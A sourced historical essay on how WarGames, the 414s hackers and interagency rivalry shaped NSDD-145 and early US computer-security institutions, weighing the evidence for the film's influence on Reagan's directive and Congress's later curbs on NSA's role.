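# WarGames, the Morris worm and the birth of computer-security institutions

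## Computer security before 1983

Two American computer-security institutions of the 1980s followed events that did little lasting damage. In 1983 the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war, led President Ronald Reagan to ask whether outsiders could break into such machines. On 17 September 1984 he signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of the government's telecommunications and computer systems. In November 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer over a network without human help and disabled thousands of machines. Within weeks the US Defense Department was funding the first computer emergency response team, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

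The film and the worm were both non-catastrophic shocks, events that alarm officials or the public without causing mass harm and so can prompt new institutions. People who want permanent bodies to deal with AI failures now cite them as precedents. Whether they are good precedents depends on whether a shock that does little harm can create a lasting institution or mostly speeds up work officials had already begun. Judging that requires knowing what existed before the film came out. By then, experts had been publishing warnings for sixteen years, but few offices were responsible for computer security.

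### Shared computers and telephone lines

Early computer security depended mainly on locking the computer room, since anyone who could not enter it could not get at the data. Computers ran jobs in batches, one after another, and between jobs the operators could erase the memory and remove the tapes that held secret data.

Time-sharing changed computer security by letting many people use one computer at once. The computer gave each person's program a brief turn on the processor, switching so quickly that nobody noticed the wait. Computers were very expensive, so sharing one saved a lot of money. But it also put everyone's files in the same machine, where only the operating system (the software that schedules the work and hands out memory) kept them apart. Users also no longer had to be in the same room as the computer. They typed at terminals, sometimes in another city, and reached it over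 telephone lines. A modem at each end converted digital signals into tones that the line could carry, and back again. A computer with a dial-up modem would answer anyone who rang its number, and after that the main barrier was normally a password.

The ARPANET connected computers owned by different organisations. The Defense Department's research agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA) began building it in 1969, and someone with accounts on several machines could log in to one from another, send mail or move files. In *Coordinating Across Chaos*, a dissertation on the internet, which grew out of the ARPANET, Chaudhary (2019) points out that problems can spread from one part of a network to another simply because the parts are connected. No single owner can fix them, so defence depends on organisations helping each other.

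### The warnings, 1965 to 1972

*American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999) traces concern about computer security to industry. In 1965 SDC, a Californian computer firm, held a conference because it feared that networks would open computer files to unauthorised users. Willis Ware, head of the computer sciences division at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close military ties, took the lead on the issue. Ware also sat on an advisory board of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. He rang the NSA's director, General Marshall Carter, to say that a new problem was coming and that no other agency had the expertise to handle it.

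Two years later, Ware (1967) presented *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* at a computer conference in Atlantic City, examining each part of a shared computer for ways information could leak out. An operator could replace the control program with a rigged one. A maintenance engineer could rewire the circuits so that the protection only seemed to work. Outsiders could tap the lines or pick up radio signals from the electronics. Some university systems let each user keep one password permanently, which Ware thought was probably unwise even for civilian data because such passwords were easy to steal.

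Ware's remarks on authority matter most for the later story. The technical precautions for military secrets and for private data were much the same. But people who handled military secrets worked under federal rules and discipline, with a security officer answerable for the measures, while the users of a commercial system might come from many firms and have no common authority. It was also unclear who would certify that a civilian system was safe, and its buyer might have only the manufacturer's word. Ware suggested that civilians might need some establishment to monitor and enforce security measures, but he did not develop the idea.

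The Defense Department had a more immediate problem, because its security rules prohibited shared computers of this kind while its installations were buying more and more of them. In October 1967 ARPA assembled a task force under Ware, with members from NSA, the CIA, universities and computer firms. Its Defense Science Board report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), concluded that existing technology could make a shared computer acceptably safe if every user had a security clearance and worked at a guarded terminal on a protected line. The technology was not adequate for systems that also served users without clearances over ordinary lines, and the task force advised against putting classified data on such a system unless its owners could accept a significant risk of leaks.

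In a covering memorandum, Ware asked the department to relax its rules immediately so that the military could run shared systems and learn from them. He also asked for a "technical agent" to certify systems as secure. The agent could be an existing agency such as NSA or a new multi-service body staffed and operated by a contractor. Because the problem would reach beyond defence, he wanted the report to go to other agencies and to industry.

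That last request failed. Almost nothing in the Defense Science Board report came from secret sources, but officials classified it Confidential until October 1975 because they feared readers would take it for government policy. In a foreword to its 1979 reissue, Ware wrote that civilian agencies and industry had generally had no access to the report, although some of its ideas had reached the technical literature.

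Meanwhile, groups called tiger teams were attacking computer systems with the owners' consent to look for vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. In 1972, Johnson writes, the Defense Intelligence Agency let NSA and others attack a set of databases it had designed for users with different clearances. By the end, an attacker at a distant terminal had seized control of the system, and the agency never got the accreditation it wanted.

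The Air Force commissioned a fuller study that same year. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported on behalf of a panel of ten specialists that no tiger team they knew of had ever failed. The panel still thought little of these exercises as tests. Although a successful break-in shows that a flaw exists, a failed attempt shows nothing, because nobody knows what the team overlooked.

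The panel's explanation was that designers had planned for accidents and had dismissed the idea of an enemy among the users. Nor could owners repair their way out. After one successful break-in, a user and a manufacturer spent 10 to 15 person-years making more than 250 changes to a large system, and a second team got in with less than a person-week of work. Anderson set out what each level of repair would cost and what an attacker would then have to spend:

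| Condition of the system | Cost to the owner | Cost to break in |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | none | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts of the operating system rewritten | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| New design from scratch | $10 million | no way in |

These estimates come from people who were seeking funding, and the last row describes a machine that nobody had built yet. The difference between the first two rows is better supported because it is based on actual break-ins.

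Anderson's panel therefore wanted the Air Force to start from a "security kernel", a small core of software that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or another program against a list of what its user may do. The kernel has to be resistant to tampering, impossible to bypass, and small enough to test completely. One Honeywell operating system of the time, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too big. The panel estimated that a prototype would cost about $8 million over six years. It also estimated that, for lack of a kernel, the Air Force was spending roughly $100 million a year on such things as separate machines for separate levels of secrecy.

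One passage of the study bears directly on the question Reagan would ask eleven years later. The panel wrote that the military's worldwide command-and-control system ran on Honeywell 6000 series computers, whose operating system had major flaws that let a user subvert its security controls. The Air Force had approved the study for public release, so these flaws were not secret. But the panel had in mind people who could already write and run programs on the computer, so it did not follow that a stranger with a telephone could do the same.

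### What the government did about it

Research along Anderson's lines went ahead. Working notes from late 1972 by Schell, Downey and Popek, three Air Force officers in the office that commissioned the study, mention a mathematical model of secure systems already under way at MITRE, a non-profit research contractor. From 1974 to 1976 MIT, Honeywell and MITRE worked on a kernel for Multics, a large time-sharing system, and UCLA began one for a smaller machine. These were designs and prototypes. Anderson had meanwhile judged that the earlier report by Ware's task force had not had its intended impact and might even have done harm, because a system could meet its criteria and still be insecure.

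Finding an agency to take charge went even more slowly, mainly because many people at NSA did not want the job. In 1967 the Defense Supply Agency formally asked for NSA to become the computer-security authority, but NSA's charter covered computers only where they used cipher equipment. In 1969 NSA's deputy director, Louis Tordella, conceded a moral responsibility but offered help only to other intelligence agencies. In 1973 he made the head of communications security responsible for computer security, and a small technical information centre opened to support federal agencies. NSA then asked for 67 posts in the 1975 budget and did not get them, partly because its role was still controversial. Johnson judges that little happened before the end of the decade.

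The deadlock ended after Stephen Walker, a Pentagon staff member who had once worked at NSA, told the agency's new director, Bobby Inman, that people in the Secretary of Defense's office wanted NSA to lead computer security for the whole federal government. Inman agreed, and the DoD Computer Security Center opened at NSA on 1 January 1981, nearly eleven years after Ware had asked for a technical agent. It had a small staff and worked in borrowed rooms because the money for its building went to another laboratory. The center opened two years before *WarGames*, so the film did not start the government's work on computer security, and nothing in Johnson's account ties the center's creation to public alarm.

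### Who was responsible in early 1983

The government's written policy dealt instead with Soviet interception of American telecommunications. One presidential directive, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes, ordered officials to move classified traffic in threatened areas from microwave links to secure cable. President Carter's later memorandum, *A National Integrated Telecommunications Protection Policy* (1977), opened a broader review, which led to PD-24, a directive of 16 November 1977.

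PD-24 divided the work between two departments. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Subcommittee Meeting*, the Secretary of Defense became responsible for protecting classified communications and unclassified ones that bore on national security. The Secretary of Commerce took the government's other unclassified communications and dealt with private companies. A subcommittee under the president's science adviser settled overlaps case by case. PD-24 also did away with the old US Communications Security Board. (Johnson credits NSDD-145 with that, but the minutes date from the time and are explicit.)

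PD-24 did not cover computers as such, at least as CIA officials read it. The CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*, written while the replacement was in draft, lists "all automated systems including word processors" as something the new directive would add. It also notes that PD-24 let the head of each department organise communications security as they saw fit. NSA's *Protection of Government Contractor Telecommunications* (1984) fits that reading, since as late as June 1984 department heads had to set the procedures for their contractors, while NSA's director could "assist" and "recommend".

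The bodies with some part in the matter at the start of 1983 were these:

| Body | What it could do | Where its reach ended |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's communications-security arm | Produced the government's codes and ciphers, and advised on protecting communications | Could not compel agencies to use its products |
| National Communications Security Committee, under PD-24 | Set national policy, for instance on satellite links in 1982 | Telecommunications only |
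| DoD Computer Security Center | Evaluated the security of computer systems | Had no mission to serve civilian agencies |
| National Bureau of Standards (NBS), in the Commerce Department | Wrote standards, including one for encryption | Left classified systems to NSA, and relied on NSA's help for the encryption standard |

Even the oldest of them, NSA's communications-security arm, was in poor shape. Walter Deeley, who took it over in 1983, later told Congress that he would have ranked the United States "in the top half of the Third World countries" at protecting its communications. Johnson quotes him as saying that he found fewer than 2,000 people, no charter to change anything and customers who did not want the products. As a new chief who needed support from Congress, Deeley had reason to describe what he inherited as bad, but the other documents also clearly show the limits on NSA's powers.

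So nobody had authority over computer security across the government. None of these bodies was responsible for incident response, which means detecting, containing, analysing and repairing a security failure, and warning others who may be affected. The main recommendations of Ware's task force and Anderson's panel had been about designing and certifying systems to keep intruders out. A computer centre that found an intruder in early 1983 could ring the manufacturer, or colleagues its staff knew at other sites. No national office was collecting reports of break-ins, and nobody had a duty to warn other sites on the network.

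## WarGames and the drafting of NSDD-145, 1983–1984

*WarGames* opened in the United States on 3 June 1983. David Lightman, a clever, bored high-school student, wants to play a company's new computer games before they go on sale. He has his home computer dial every number in the company's area to find other computers, and one of them displays a list of games ending with "Global Thermonuclear War". Lightman works out a password left by the machine's designer and starts to play, unaware that he has reached a military computer at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. The officers there mistake his simulated Soviet attack for a real one. The computer, which has replaced the crews whose job was to launch the missiles, keeps trying to win the game until it determines that neither side can win.

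### How the writers researched the film

Lawrence Lasker got his first idea for the script, which did not involve computers, from a television documentary about Stephen Hawking. He imagined a scientist who could no longer express his discoveries and needed a brilliant young delinquent to express them for him. Walter Parkes, his former room-mate at Yale, had a similar boy in mind. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls that the plot came together only when an acquaintance told them that people connected computers over telephone lines.

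A hacker friend supplied the method, "demon-dialing." *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) describes software that had a modem ring each number in an area code twice before moving to the next. If another modem answered, the software recorded the number so the hacker could call back. David Scott Lewis, who advised on the film and says Lightman is mostly modelled on him, told MEL Magazine that he had done a lot of this as a teenager.

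The writers still doubted that the military would leave an important computer on a public line. Lasker lived near the RAND Corporation and rang its public affairs office, which put him in touch with Willis Ware. According to Kaplan, Ware had helped design the software for NORAD's real computer. Ware told the writers that officially the machine had no outside connection, but that some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends. Lasker and Kaplan both tell the story this way, but they told it decades later, and Ware died in 2013. Their accounts are weak evidence about NORAD itself, though they fit the carelessness Ware had been describing in print since 1967.

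A stranger who got through an open port would still have needed an account on the machine, even to exploit the flaws that Anderson's panel had reported in 1972. The screenwriters solved this problem with the designer's forgotten password, which was plausible enough. The computer's power to launch missiles by itself was much less plausible. When Lasker and Parkes toured NORAD, its commander, General James Hartinger, told them that the Defense Department was always pressing him to take people out of the loop so that things could move faster. In the film, the military has given in to this pressure. Hartinger said that there had been false alarms, and that he slept well because he knew he was in charge.

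### The screening and the question

Lasker had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' Saturday dinner parties. Shortly before the film opened, he rang Nancy Reagan's office and arranged for the president to see it. *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) confirms that the Reagans watched it at Camp David on Saturday 4 June.

Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who watched WarGames with the Reagans, told MEL Magazine that everyone was quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor replied that it could, because he had himself used the ring from a drinks can to get a payphone to work, as the boy does in the film.

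The following days are less certain, because two writers told the story 25 years apart and the later version has much more in it. Lou Cannon, who had covered Reagan for the *Washington Post*, published the earlier version in a 1991 biography. *The Child Monarch*, Hertzberg's review of that biography, reports from it that Reagan "couldn't stop talking about" the film. Movie Mom's *Wired's 25th Anniversary Tribute to 'Wargames'* (2008), relaying Cannon's account from *WIRED* magazine, adds that Reagan held a closed-door briefing with some moderate members of Congress days after the screening. Kotaku's *WarGames*, which summarises the same *WIRED* article, says the lawmakers asked him not to give away the ending.

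Kaplan's 2016 article added the part about computer security. In his account, the meeting takes place on Wednesday 8 June, with Reagan's national-security advisers and 16 members of Congress. Reagan puts down his index cards, asks whether anyone has seen the film and describes the plot in detail, while some of the lawmakers suppress smiles. He then asks General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey says he will look into it. A week later he reports that "the problem is much worse than you think."

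Kaplan says he drew on interviews with participants and on documents in the Reagan Library. In a forum post, *On June 3, 1983, "WarGames" premiered*, mahatmakanejeeves (2023) sets Cannon's version beside Kaplan's. In Cannon's version, at least as presented there, Reagan retells the plot but does not ask Vessey a question.

Papers from that week support Kaplan's account of the setting. The White House's *Briefing Papers for President's Scheduled Appointments* (1983) show that Reagan met congressional leaders of both parties on the morning of 8 June to discuss the recent economic summit at Williamsburg and a new American position in START, the talks with the Soviet Union on reducing long-range nuclear weapons. A staff memo lists 16 members of Congress as attending, and the list of planned participants includes Vessey. The timetable left 20 minutes for comments and discussion, easily enough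 time to describe a film's plot. Nothing in the folder mentions *WarGames*, but staff had written most of it before the meeting. Since Kaplan had used the library's documents, the matching number of lawmakers shows only that he described a real meeting and cannot confirm what Reagan said there.

Cannon may have had a different meeting in mind. According to his diary, Reagan discussed arms control on 7 June with a "select group" of members of Congress and, an hour later, with a select group of senators. A briefing for some moderates sounds more like one of those meetings than a session with party leaders such as Strom Thurmond and Trent Lott. Reagan may also have told the story more than once, as Hertzberg's description suggests.

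Vessey's reply is harder to date. A week after the meeting was 15 June, when Reagan got back from New Mexico in the late afternoon and met the vice-president, the secretaries of state and defense, the CIA's deputy director and several aides. The diary lists everyone he met, and Vessey is not among them. Reagan took part in a National Security Council meeting the next morning. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Vessey would normally have attended, so he may have answered then, and "a week later" would be off by only a day.

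According to Kaplan, the answer came from Donald Latham, a former NSA analyst who was by then the assistant secretary of defense for command, control, communications and intelligence. Latham could reply quickly because he knew that NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he assumed that other countries could one day do the same to the United States. He was also an old friend of Ware's. Kaplan writes, in an extract from his book reprinted by MEL Magazine, that it was "only natural" that Vessey's staff would forward the question to Latham. That sounds more like Kaplan's inference than something a witness told him.

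Another reason for caution is that Nancy Reagan's question at Camp David, as Weinberg remembers it, is almost the same as the one that, in Kaplan's account, the president asked four days later. Reagan may have repeated his wife's question, or someone may have misremembered who asked it and when.

Weinberg also took the film's subject to be nuclear weapons. He thought it strengthened Reagan's wish to be rid of them, and he remembered Reagan mentioning it to the congressmen. He denied that films changed Reagan's policies, though as a former press aide he had a reason to deny it. Hertzberg's summary of Cannon supports his view of the film's subject, since it lists *WarGames* among the "peace movies" that Reagan loved.

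It seems safe to say that the film impressed Reagan and that he told lawmakers about it. It is plausible that he also asked about the security of military computers, but that claim depends on what people told Kaplan some thirty years later.

### The revision of PD-24

Kaplan writes that the question set off a series of memos and studies that ended 15 months later in NSDD-145. Declassified CIA papers partly check his account, because the agency took part in the drafting and opposed much of it.

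On 7 September 1983 a CIA communications official sent the agency's deputy director an early draft of NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The official's cover note explained that Kenneth de Graffenreid, of the National Security Council (NSC) staff, had convened a small group from the Defense Department, NSA, the CIA, Commerce and the Treasury to rewrite PD-24, President Carter's directive on protecting telecommunications. The group received a draft prepared by NSA at its first meeting, on 29 August, and the version attached to the note when it met again on 6 September.

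The official warned that the draft now included "Automated Information Systems", meaning computers and word processors. The addition significantly changed the directive's scope, and NSA's role was more controversial than it had been under PD-24. The official also wanted to avoid a repeat of NSDD-97, another telecommunications directive, which the White House had issued without adequately consulting the agencies it affected.

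The group first met 86 days after the screening. The sheet does not show when NSA wrote its draft, so NSA could have started in June, after a question from the president. But the agency had older reasons for wanting a new directive. In NSA's own history, Johnson describes a struggle over communications-security policy that continued from the Carter years. Bobby Inman, then NSA's director, was sure Carter would give more authority to the Commerce Department, so he stalled and hoped for a better decision from the next administration. Reagan's officials were inclined from the start to give the job to the Defense Department.

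Johnson credits the directive to a group of NSC staff under de Graffenreid who pushed hard for NSA's involvement. He lists what strengthened their case: Soviet interception of telephone calls inside the United States, poor security at the Moscow embassy, the exposure of the Walker spy ring, and worry that someone might break into American computers. He does not mention *WarGames* in this account. But John Walker, who sold cipher keys to the Soviet Union, was not arrested until May 1985, after Reagan had signed NSDD-145. People therefore attached at least one of Johnson's causes to the directive later, and they may have done the same with the film.

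The May 1983 minutes, *Director of Central Intelligence Security Committee Computer Security Subcommittee* (1983), are better evidence because the film could not have influenced them. On 17 May, 18 days before the screening, officials from the intelligence agencies, the armed services and several civilian departments met a consultant hired by the intelligence community's staff. The consultant was to review the structure, policy and standards of computer security across the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. The work would take about a year and produce a five-year programme and budget. It would include case studies of vulnerabilities and address the need for support from the executive branch and Congress.

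The same officials were also rewriting their rules for computers that held foreign intelligence. The existing rules left out telecommunications systems, and the officials' briefing slides described this omission as confusing and apparently inconsistent. They had identified a way to deal with it by April 1982 but had still not settled the matter by May 1983. One slide gave the reason as "Problem is political". Officials who worked on computer security were therefore already familiar with the idea of covering computers and telecommunications with one policy when the CIA's official treated it in September as a big change to PD-24.

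The review and the new rules concerned only intelligence and defence. De Graffenreid's group wanted to cover the computers of the whole government and encourage private companies to protect theirs. None of the May papers explains this wider scope or shows anyone rewriting PD-24 itself before June. If the president's question changed anything in the text, it was most likely the scope.

Latham's role does not settle whether WarGames prompted NSDD-145. Kaplan calls him the directive's main author, whereas the CIA's official and Johnson give the central role to de Graffenreid's group, and the official says NSA wrote the draft. These accounts may be compatible, since the Defense Department had people in the group. But a CIA comparison of PD-24 and NSDD-145 notes that under PD-24 the assistant secretary in Latham's position chaired the national committee on communications security. Any revision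 of PD-24 would therefore have come to him, whether or not the president had seen the film.

### The CIA's objections

The debate over the following year was mostly about NSA. CIA officials compared PD-24 with a new draft directive in a document catalogued under 29 September 1963 (evidently a slip for 1983). They pointed out that PD-24 had made NSA's director one of ten equal members of the national committee, while the new draft named the director "National Manager" for the security of both telecommunications and information systems. The officials expected this to give NSA the dominant influence over how the whole government used computers, and they wanted the title struck out. They also doubted that NSA had shown any expertise in computer security.

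The CIA and NSA had taken several extra years to agree on how to connect their secure telephone systems because NSA insisted on a right to inspect the CIA's equipment. The CIA's member of the drafting group had therefore already had the wording changed to require NSA to get permission from the head of an agency before inspecting the agency's facilities, rather than from a junior official who might not see the implications.

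CIA officials compared the draft with PD-24 point by point and raised concerns beyond their own agency's interests. The draft called for ways to protect some information belonging to private companies and citizens, and they thought it was a legal question for the attorney general whether a military agency could properly pursue that goal. They also expected the draft to severely curtail the work of the National Bureau of Standards, since NSA would approve every security standard and carry out all government research in the field. As they read the draft, other departments would even lose the right to buy their own computers and word processors.

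The CIA was protecting its own authority, and it probably interpreted some clauses in the most alarming way. But the concern about military control of civilian information was still serious, and Congress soon took it up.

The CIA's deputy director initially succeeded in getting a draft that covered only communications security, not computers, according to agency notes from that winter, released with names removed (CIA, 1983). But on 6 February 1984, a CIA security officer learned that NSA had prepared another draft containing "all the things we were against in the earlier version." Someone on the NSC staff "named Poindexter" (John Poindexter, later Reagan's national security adviser) had signed it. One CIA official thought the new version might not be too bad for the agency if it put more controls on the Secretary of Defense and NSA's director.

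This episode counts against the view that Reagan's question drove the directive. A draft without computers would not have dealt with the problem in the film at all, and the CIA could hardly have got one if everyone involved had known that the president was waiting for an answer. But the version signed at the White House covered computers again. The notes do not record why. The president's interest may have mattered at that point, or NSA may have had a better ally on the NSC staff than the CIA did.

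A later, undated draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, looks like the resulting compromise. It covers computers and makes NSA's director the national manager. But NSA needs a department head's approval to examine the department's facilities, the new steering group must follow the CIA director's policies on protecting intelligence sources, and the draft adds no new review of computer purchases. The new bodies would also concentrate at first on computers connected to telecommunications lines, like the one Lightman finds in the film. That limit would initially have kept NSA away from many ordinary office machines.

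The introduction to this draft had also changed. The September 1983 version mentioned interception and "unauthorized electronic access" without identifying who might be responsible. The later draft states that foreign nations extensively use technology for exploiting "electronic systems", and adds that terrorist groups and criminals could use the same technology. Kaplan takes similar wording in the signed directive as a warning that hostile powers were already hacking extensively into American computers. That reading is a stretch, because exploiting "electronic systems" would include listening in on telephone calls, the old worry behind PD-24.

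Five of the CIA's released papers date from after the screening, and none mentions the film or a question from the president. CIA officials may not have known where the NSC staff got their ideas, but they were looking for grounds to resist the draft, and its supporters had good reason to tell them if Reagan had personally asked for it. The omission therefore counts somewhat against Kaplan's version. Memos among the NSC staff from June to August 1983 would be a much better test. Kaplan's article mentions library documents but quotes none that connects the film with the rewriting of PD-24.

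### The 414s and the House hearing

By the time de Graffenreid's group met, there was also a real case to worry about. In August 1983 newspapers reported that the FBI was investigating a group of young men and teenagers from Milwaukee who called themselves the 414s, after the city's area code. They had used home computers and modems to get into dozens of systems, including an unclassified computer at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and one at the Sloan-Kettering cancer hospital in New York. They needed little skill, because many of the computers still accepted common passwords or the manufacturer's default ones.

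On 26 September Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the group, testified before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives, whose members also watched a clip from *WarGames*. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) mentions such clips at the hearings on whether the country needed a law against hacking. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer formerly at New America, told MEL Magazine that lawmakers called the film a realistic depiction of the threat. Congress later passed the first federal laws on computer crime.

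The evidence that WarGames influenced Congress is much firmer than the evidence that it influenced the White House. Lawmakers used the film publicly at the time while discussing what to do about computer break-ins, so the evidence doesn't depend on memories from decades later. But they also had a real intruder in front of them, and the film clip mainly made it easier for them to picture what he had done.

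The 414s also make it harder to credit the film with the change in the directive. An official in Washington who worried on 29 August about strangers dialling into government computers could have got the idea from the president's story or just as easily from the morning paper's coverage of the 414s.

### Weighing the film's part in NSDD-145

New America's article makes the boldest claim for the film, that Reagan's question and Vessey's answer led to a significant revamp of how the Defense Department handled computer security and to the anti-hacking law. Both the article and MEL Magazine's oral history take the exchange from Kaplan's book, so the three amount to one source for it. None of them mentions PD-24, the existing policy that officials were revising and over which NSA and the Commerce Department had been competing since the 1970s. Because that dispute was unresolved and the administration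 wanted the Defense Department to win it, a new directive would probably have come without the film.

There is little evidence that *WarGames* hastened NSDD-145. Reagan signed the directive 471 days after he watched the film. The consultant who met the intelligence community's officials in May 1983 expected to finish in about a year, so a new policy in the autumn of 1984 was not ahead of schedule. Much of the delay came from a fight between agencies over NSA's powers, which Reagan could have ended much earlier if he had urgently wanted the problem fixed.

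The strongest argument for the film's influence is that it may have widened the directive's scope. In May officials were reviewing computer security for intelligence and defence, and by the end of August NSA and the NSC staff wanted a presidential policy for computers across the government. Reagan saw the film in between, and if Kaplan is right, the official who answered his question was also responsible for the policy under revision. It is reasonable to guess that the film led to the wider draft, but NSA's leaders had accepted a government-wide role in computer security by 1981, and the 414s were in the news by August. Either could also explain it.

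The story's development gives another reason to doubt its neatest version. Cannon, to judge by Hertzberg's review, used the film in 1991 to show how Reagan felt about nuclear war. Johnson explained NSDD-145 in 1999 without referring to the film. Of the three, only Kaplan links the film, the question to Vessey and the directive in a single chain, and most later versions repeat his account. He may still be right, since he interviewed people who were there. But in his account Reagan's curiosity set the bureaucracy in motion, while the CIA's papers show that NSA came to the first meeting with its own draft, which put NSA in charge.

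## What NSDD-145 set up and how Congress cut it back, 1984–1990

The directive that Reagan signed on 17 September 1984 gave NSA most of what it had wanted. It put the Defense Department in charge of security for the whole government's telecommunications and computers, with NSA's director managing the work, and extended their authority to information that was not secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Computer Security Act of 1987* reproduces part of a memo in which Clinton Brooks, a special assistant to NSA's director, wrote that NSA had "engineered" the directive. The center campaigned against NSA's role, but the words are Brooks's own and fit the CIA papers in which NSA supplies the first draft. Over the next three years, Congress took back part of the authority the directive had granted.

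### Who could order what

NSDD-145 divided the work between two committees and two officials:

| Body or post | Who | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Systems Security Steering Group | The national security adviser (chairman), the secretaries of state, treasury and defense, the attorney general, the budget director and the director of central intelligence | Oversaw the directive, reviewed security budgets, approved civilian computer-security standards |
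| National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee (NTISSC) | 22 voting members from civilian departments, the armed services and the intelligence agencies | Wrote security policies for the whole government and reported each year on the state of security |
| Executive agent | The Secretary of Defense | Put the policies into effect under his signature, approved minimum standards, bought equipment for other agencies |
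| National manager | The director of NSA | Approved all standards, techniques, systems and equipment, looked for vulnerabilities in government systems, ran a centre to evaluate them |

Policies started in the NTISSC, the defense secretary signed them, and department heads had to carry them out. NSA had people at every stage. Its director was also executive secretary of the steering group, and its staff ran the NTISSC's permanent office. The NTISSC's chairman was Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who, in Kaplan's account, had answered Reagan's question about *WarGames*.

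The signed text kept the limits on inspections and purchasing reviews that the drafters had added after the CIA objected. NSA's director could recommend changes to other departments' security budgets but could not impose them. The released text sets no penalty for departments that ignored a policy and gives no budget or staff numbers for the new bodies. NBS, the civilian standards agency, fared worse than the CIA because it could now issue only the computer-security standards that the steering group approved.

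The rules for a computer depended on what information it held. Departments had to secure classified information by whatever means were necessary. They also had to protect sensitive but unclassified information in proportion to the threat. Such information is not secret by law but could do harm if lost. The government offered to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private companies, but gave them no orders. The White House justified covering unclassified information by arguing that individually harmless items can reveal secrets when someone combines enough of them. That worry is reasonable, but it sets no obvious limit on what to protect, and nobody had yet decided which information counted as sensitive.

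Reagan may have asked whether outsiders could get into military computers, and his directive, NSDD-145, dealt with keeping them out. It made no provision for incident response. The closest it came was directing NSA's director to look for vulnerabilities and pass on information about hostile threats. The released text, from which officials withheld one paragraph, does not require anyone to report a break-in. It also sets up no team to contain an intrusion or repair the damage, and no way to warn other sites during an attack.

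### The first objections, 1984–1985

Congress had asked for stronger leadership in computer security before Reagan signed NSDD-145. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) grew out of hearings at which Neal Patrick of the 414s had testified the previous autumn. The subcommittee that wrote it, chaired by Dan Glickman of Kansas, wanted the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal spending and administration, to organise technical help for civilian agencies. It also wanted better training, research on vulnerabilities and reporting of computer abuse.

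Reed (1985) compared the directive with those recommendations in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145*. Warren Reed, a director at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, testified to Glickman's subcommittee on 27 June 1985. He called NSDD-145 a step in the right direction because it finally made one structure responsible for policy. But it did not specifically deal with training, threats and vulnerabilities, or the reporting of computer abuse.

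Reed's main complaint was that nobody could tell how far the directive went. It covered unclassified information that might affect "the national security interest", a phrase nobody had defined. A broad reading could include the Transportation Department's files on hazardous materials, the Federal Aviation Administration's data on flight safety and the Federal Reserve's papers on monetary policy, while a narrow one would give social-security records no new protection. Existing laws had already made OMB, NBS and the General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, responsible for much of this work. An agency that received conflicting instructions would not know which to follow.

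The Pentagon's Latham, NSA's communications-security chief Walter Deeley, and Robert Brotzman, director of the National Computer Security Center (the new name for NSA's evaluation centre), argued before the same subcommittee that federal computers were in serious danger, that nobody was coordinating their protection and that NSA had the necessary experience.

The first part of that argument was right. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), a report on the bill that later cut back NSDD-145, describes a GAO survey of 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies. GAO found all 25 systems vulnerable. Only five had some physical, technical and administrative protection, and only two had adequate training for staff.

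It is less clear that these findings supported a role for NSA. GAO's auditors had found passwords that nobody changed and managers who had never assessed their risks. Surveys by the American Bar Association and by Richard Kusserow, inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, found that the culprits in computer fraud were often employees. A benefits office with a dishonest clerk mostly needed better supervision rather than NSA's extensive knowledge of codes and foreign spies.

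Critics also disliked how the White House had made the policy. Glickman pointed out that officials could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by calling a regulation a national security directive. Kusserow, whose department was the largest civilian one, said in October 1985 that he had not seen NSDD-145 and had no part in it. Robert Conley, who had worked on the policy at the Treasury, replied that all agencies had been invited to the meetings. Jack Brooks of Texas, chairman of the House Government Operations Committee, objected that NSA tended to classify everything.

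In September 1985 GAO told Congress that the directive required civilian agencies to get the new bodies' approval for all their activities in this field. Latham answered at the same hearings that NSDD-145 concerned only information affecting national security. Glickman had meanwhile introduced a bill, H.R. 2889, to make NBS responsible for computer-security research and training guidelines. The bill failed late in the 1985–86 Congress, in a vote under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority.

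### Poindexter's policy and the database companies

A year after Latham's assurance, the White House adopted a definition that contradicted it. John Poindexter, who now chaired the steering group as national security adviser, sent departments *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*, known as NTISSP No. 2, which took effect immediately, on 29 October 1986. Sensitive information now included anything whose loss or misuse could harm national security "or other Federal Government interests". Those interests covered economic, financial, industrial, agricultural, law-enforcement and other information, as well as personal and commercial details that citizens had given the government.

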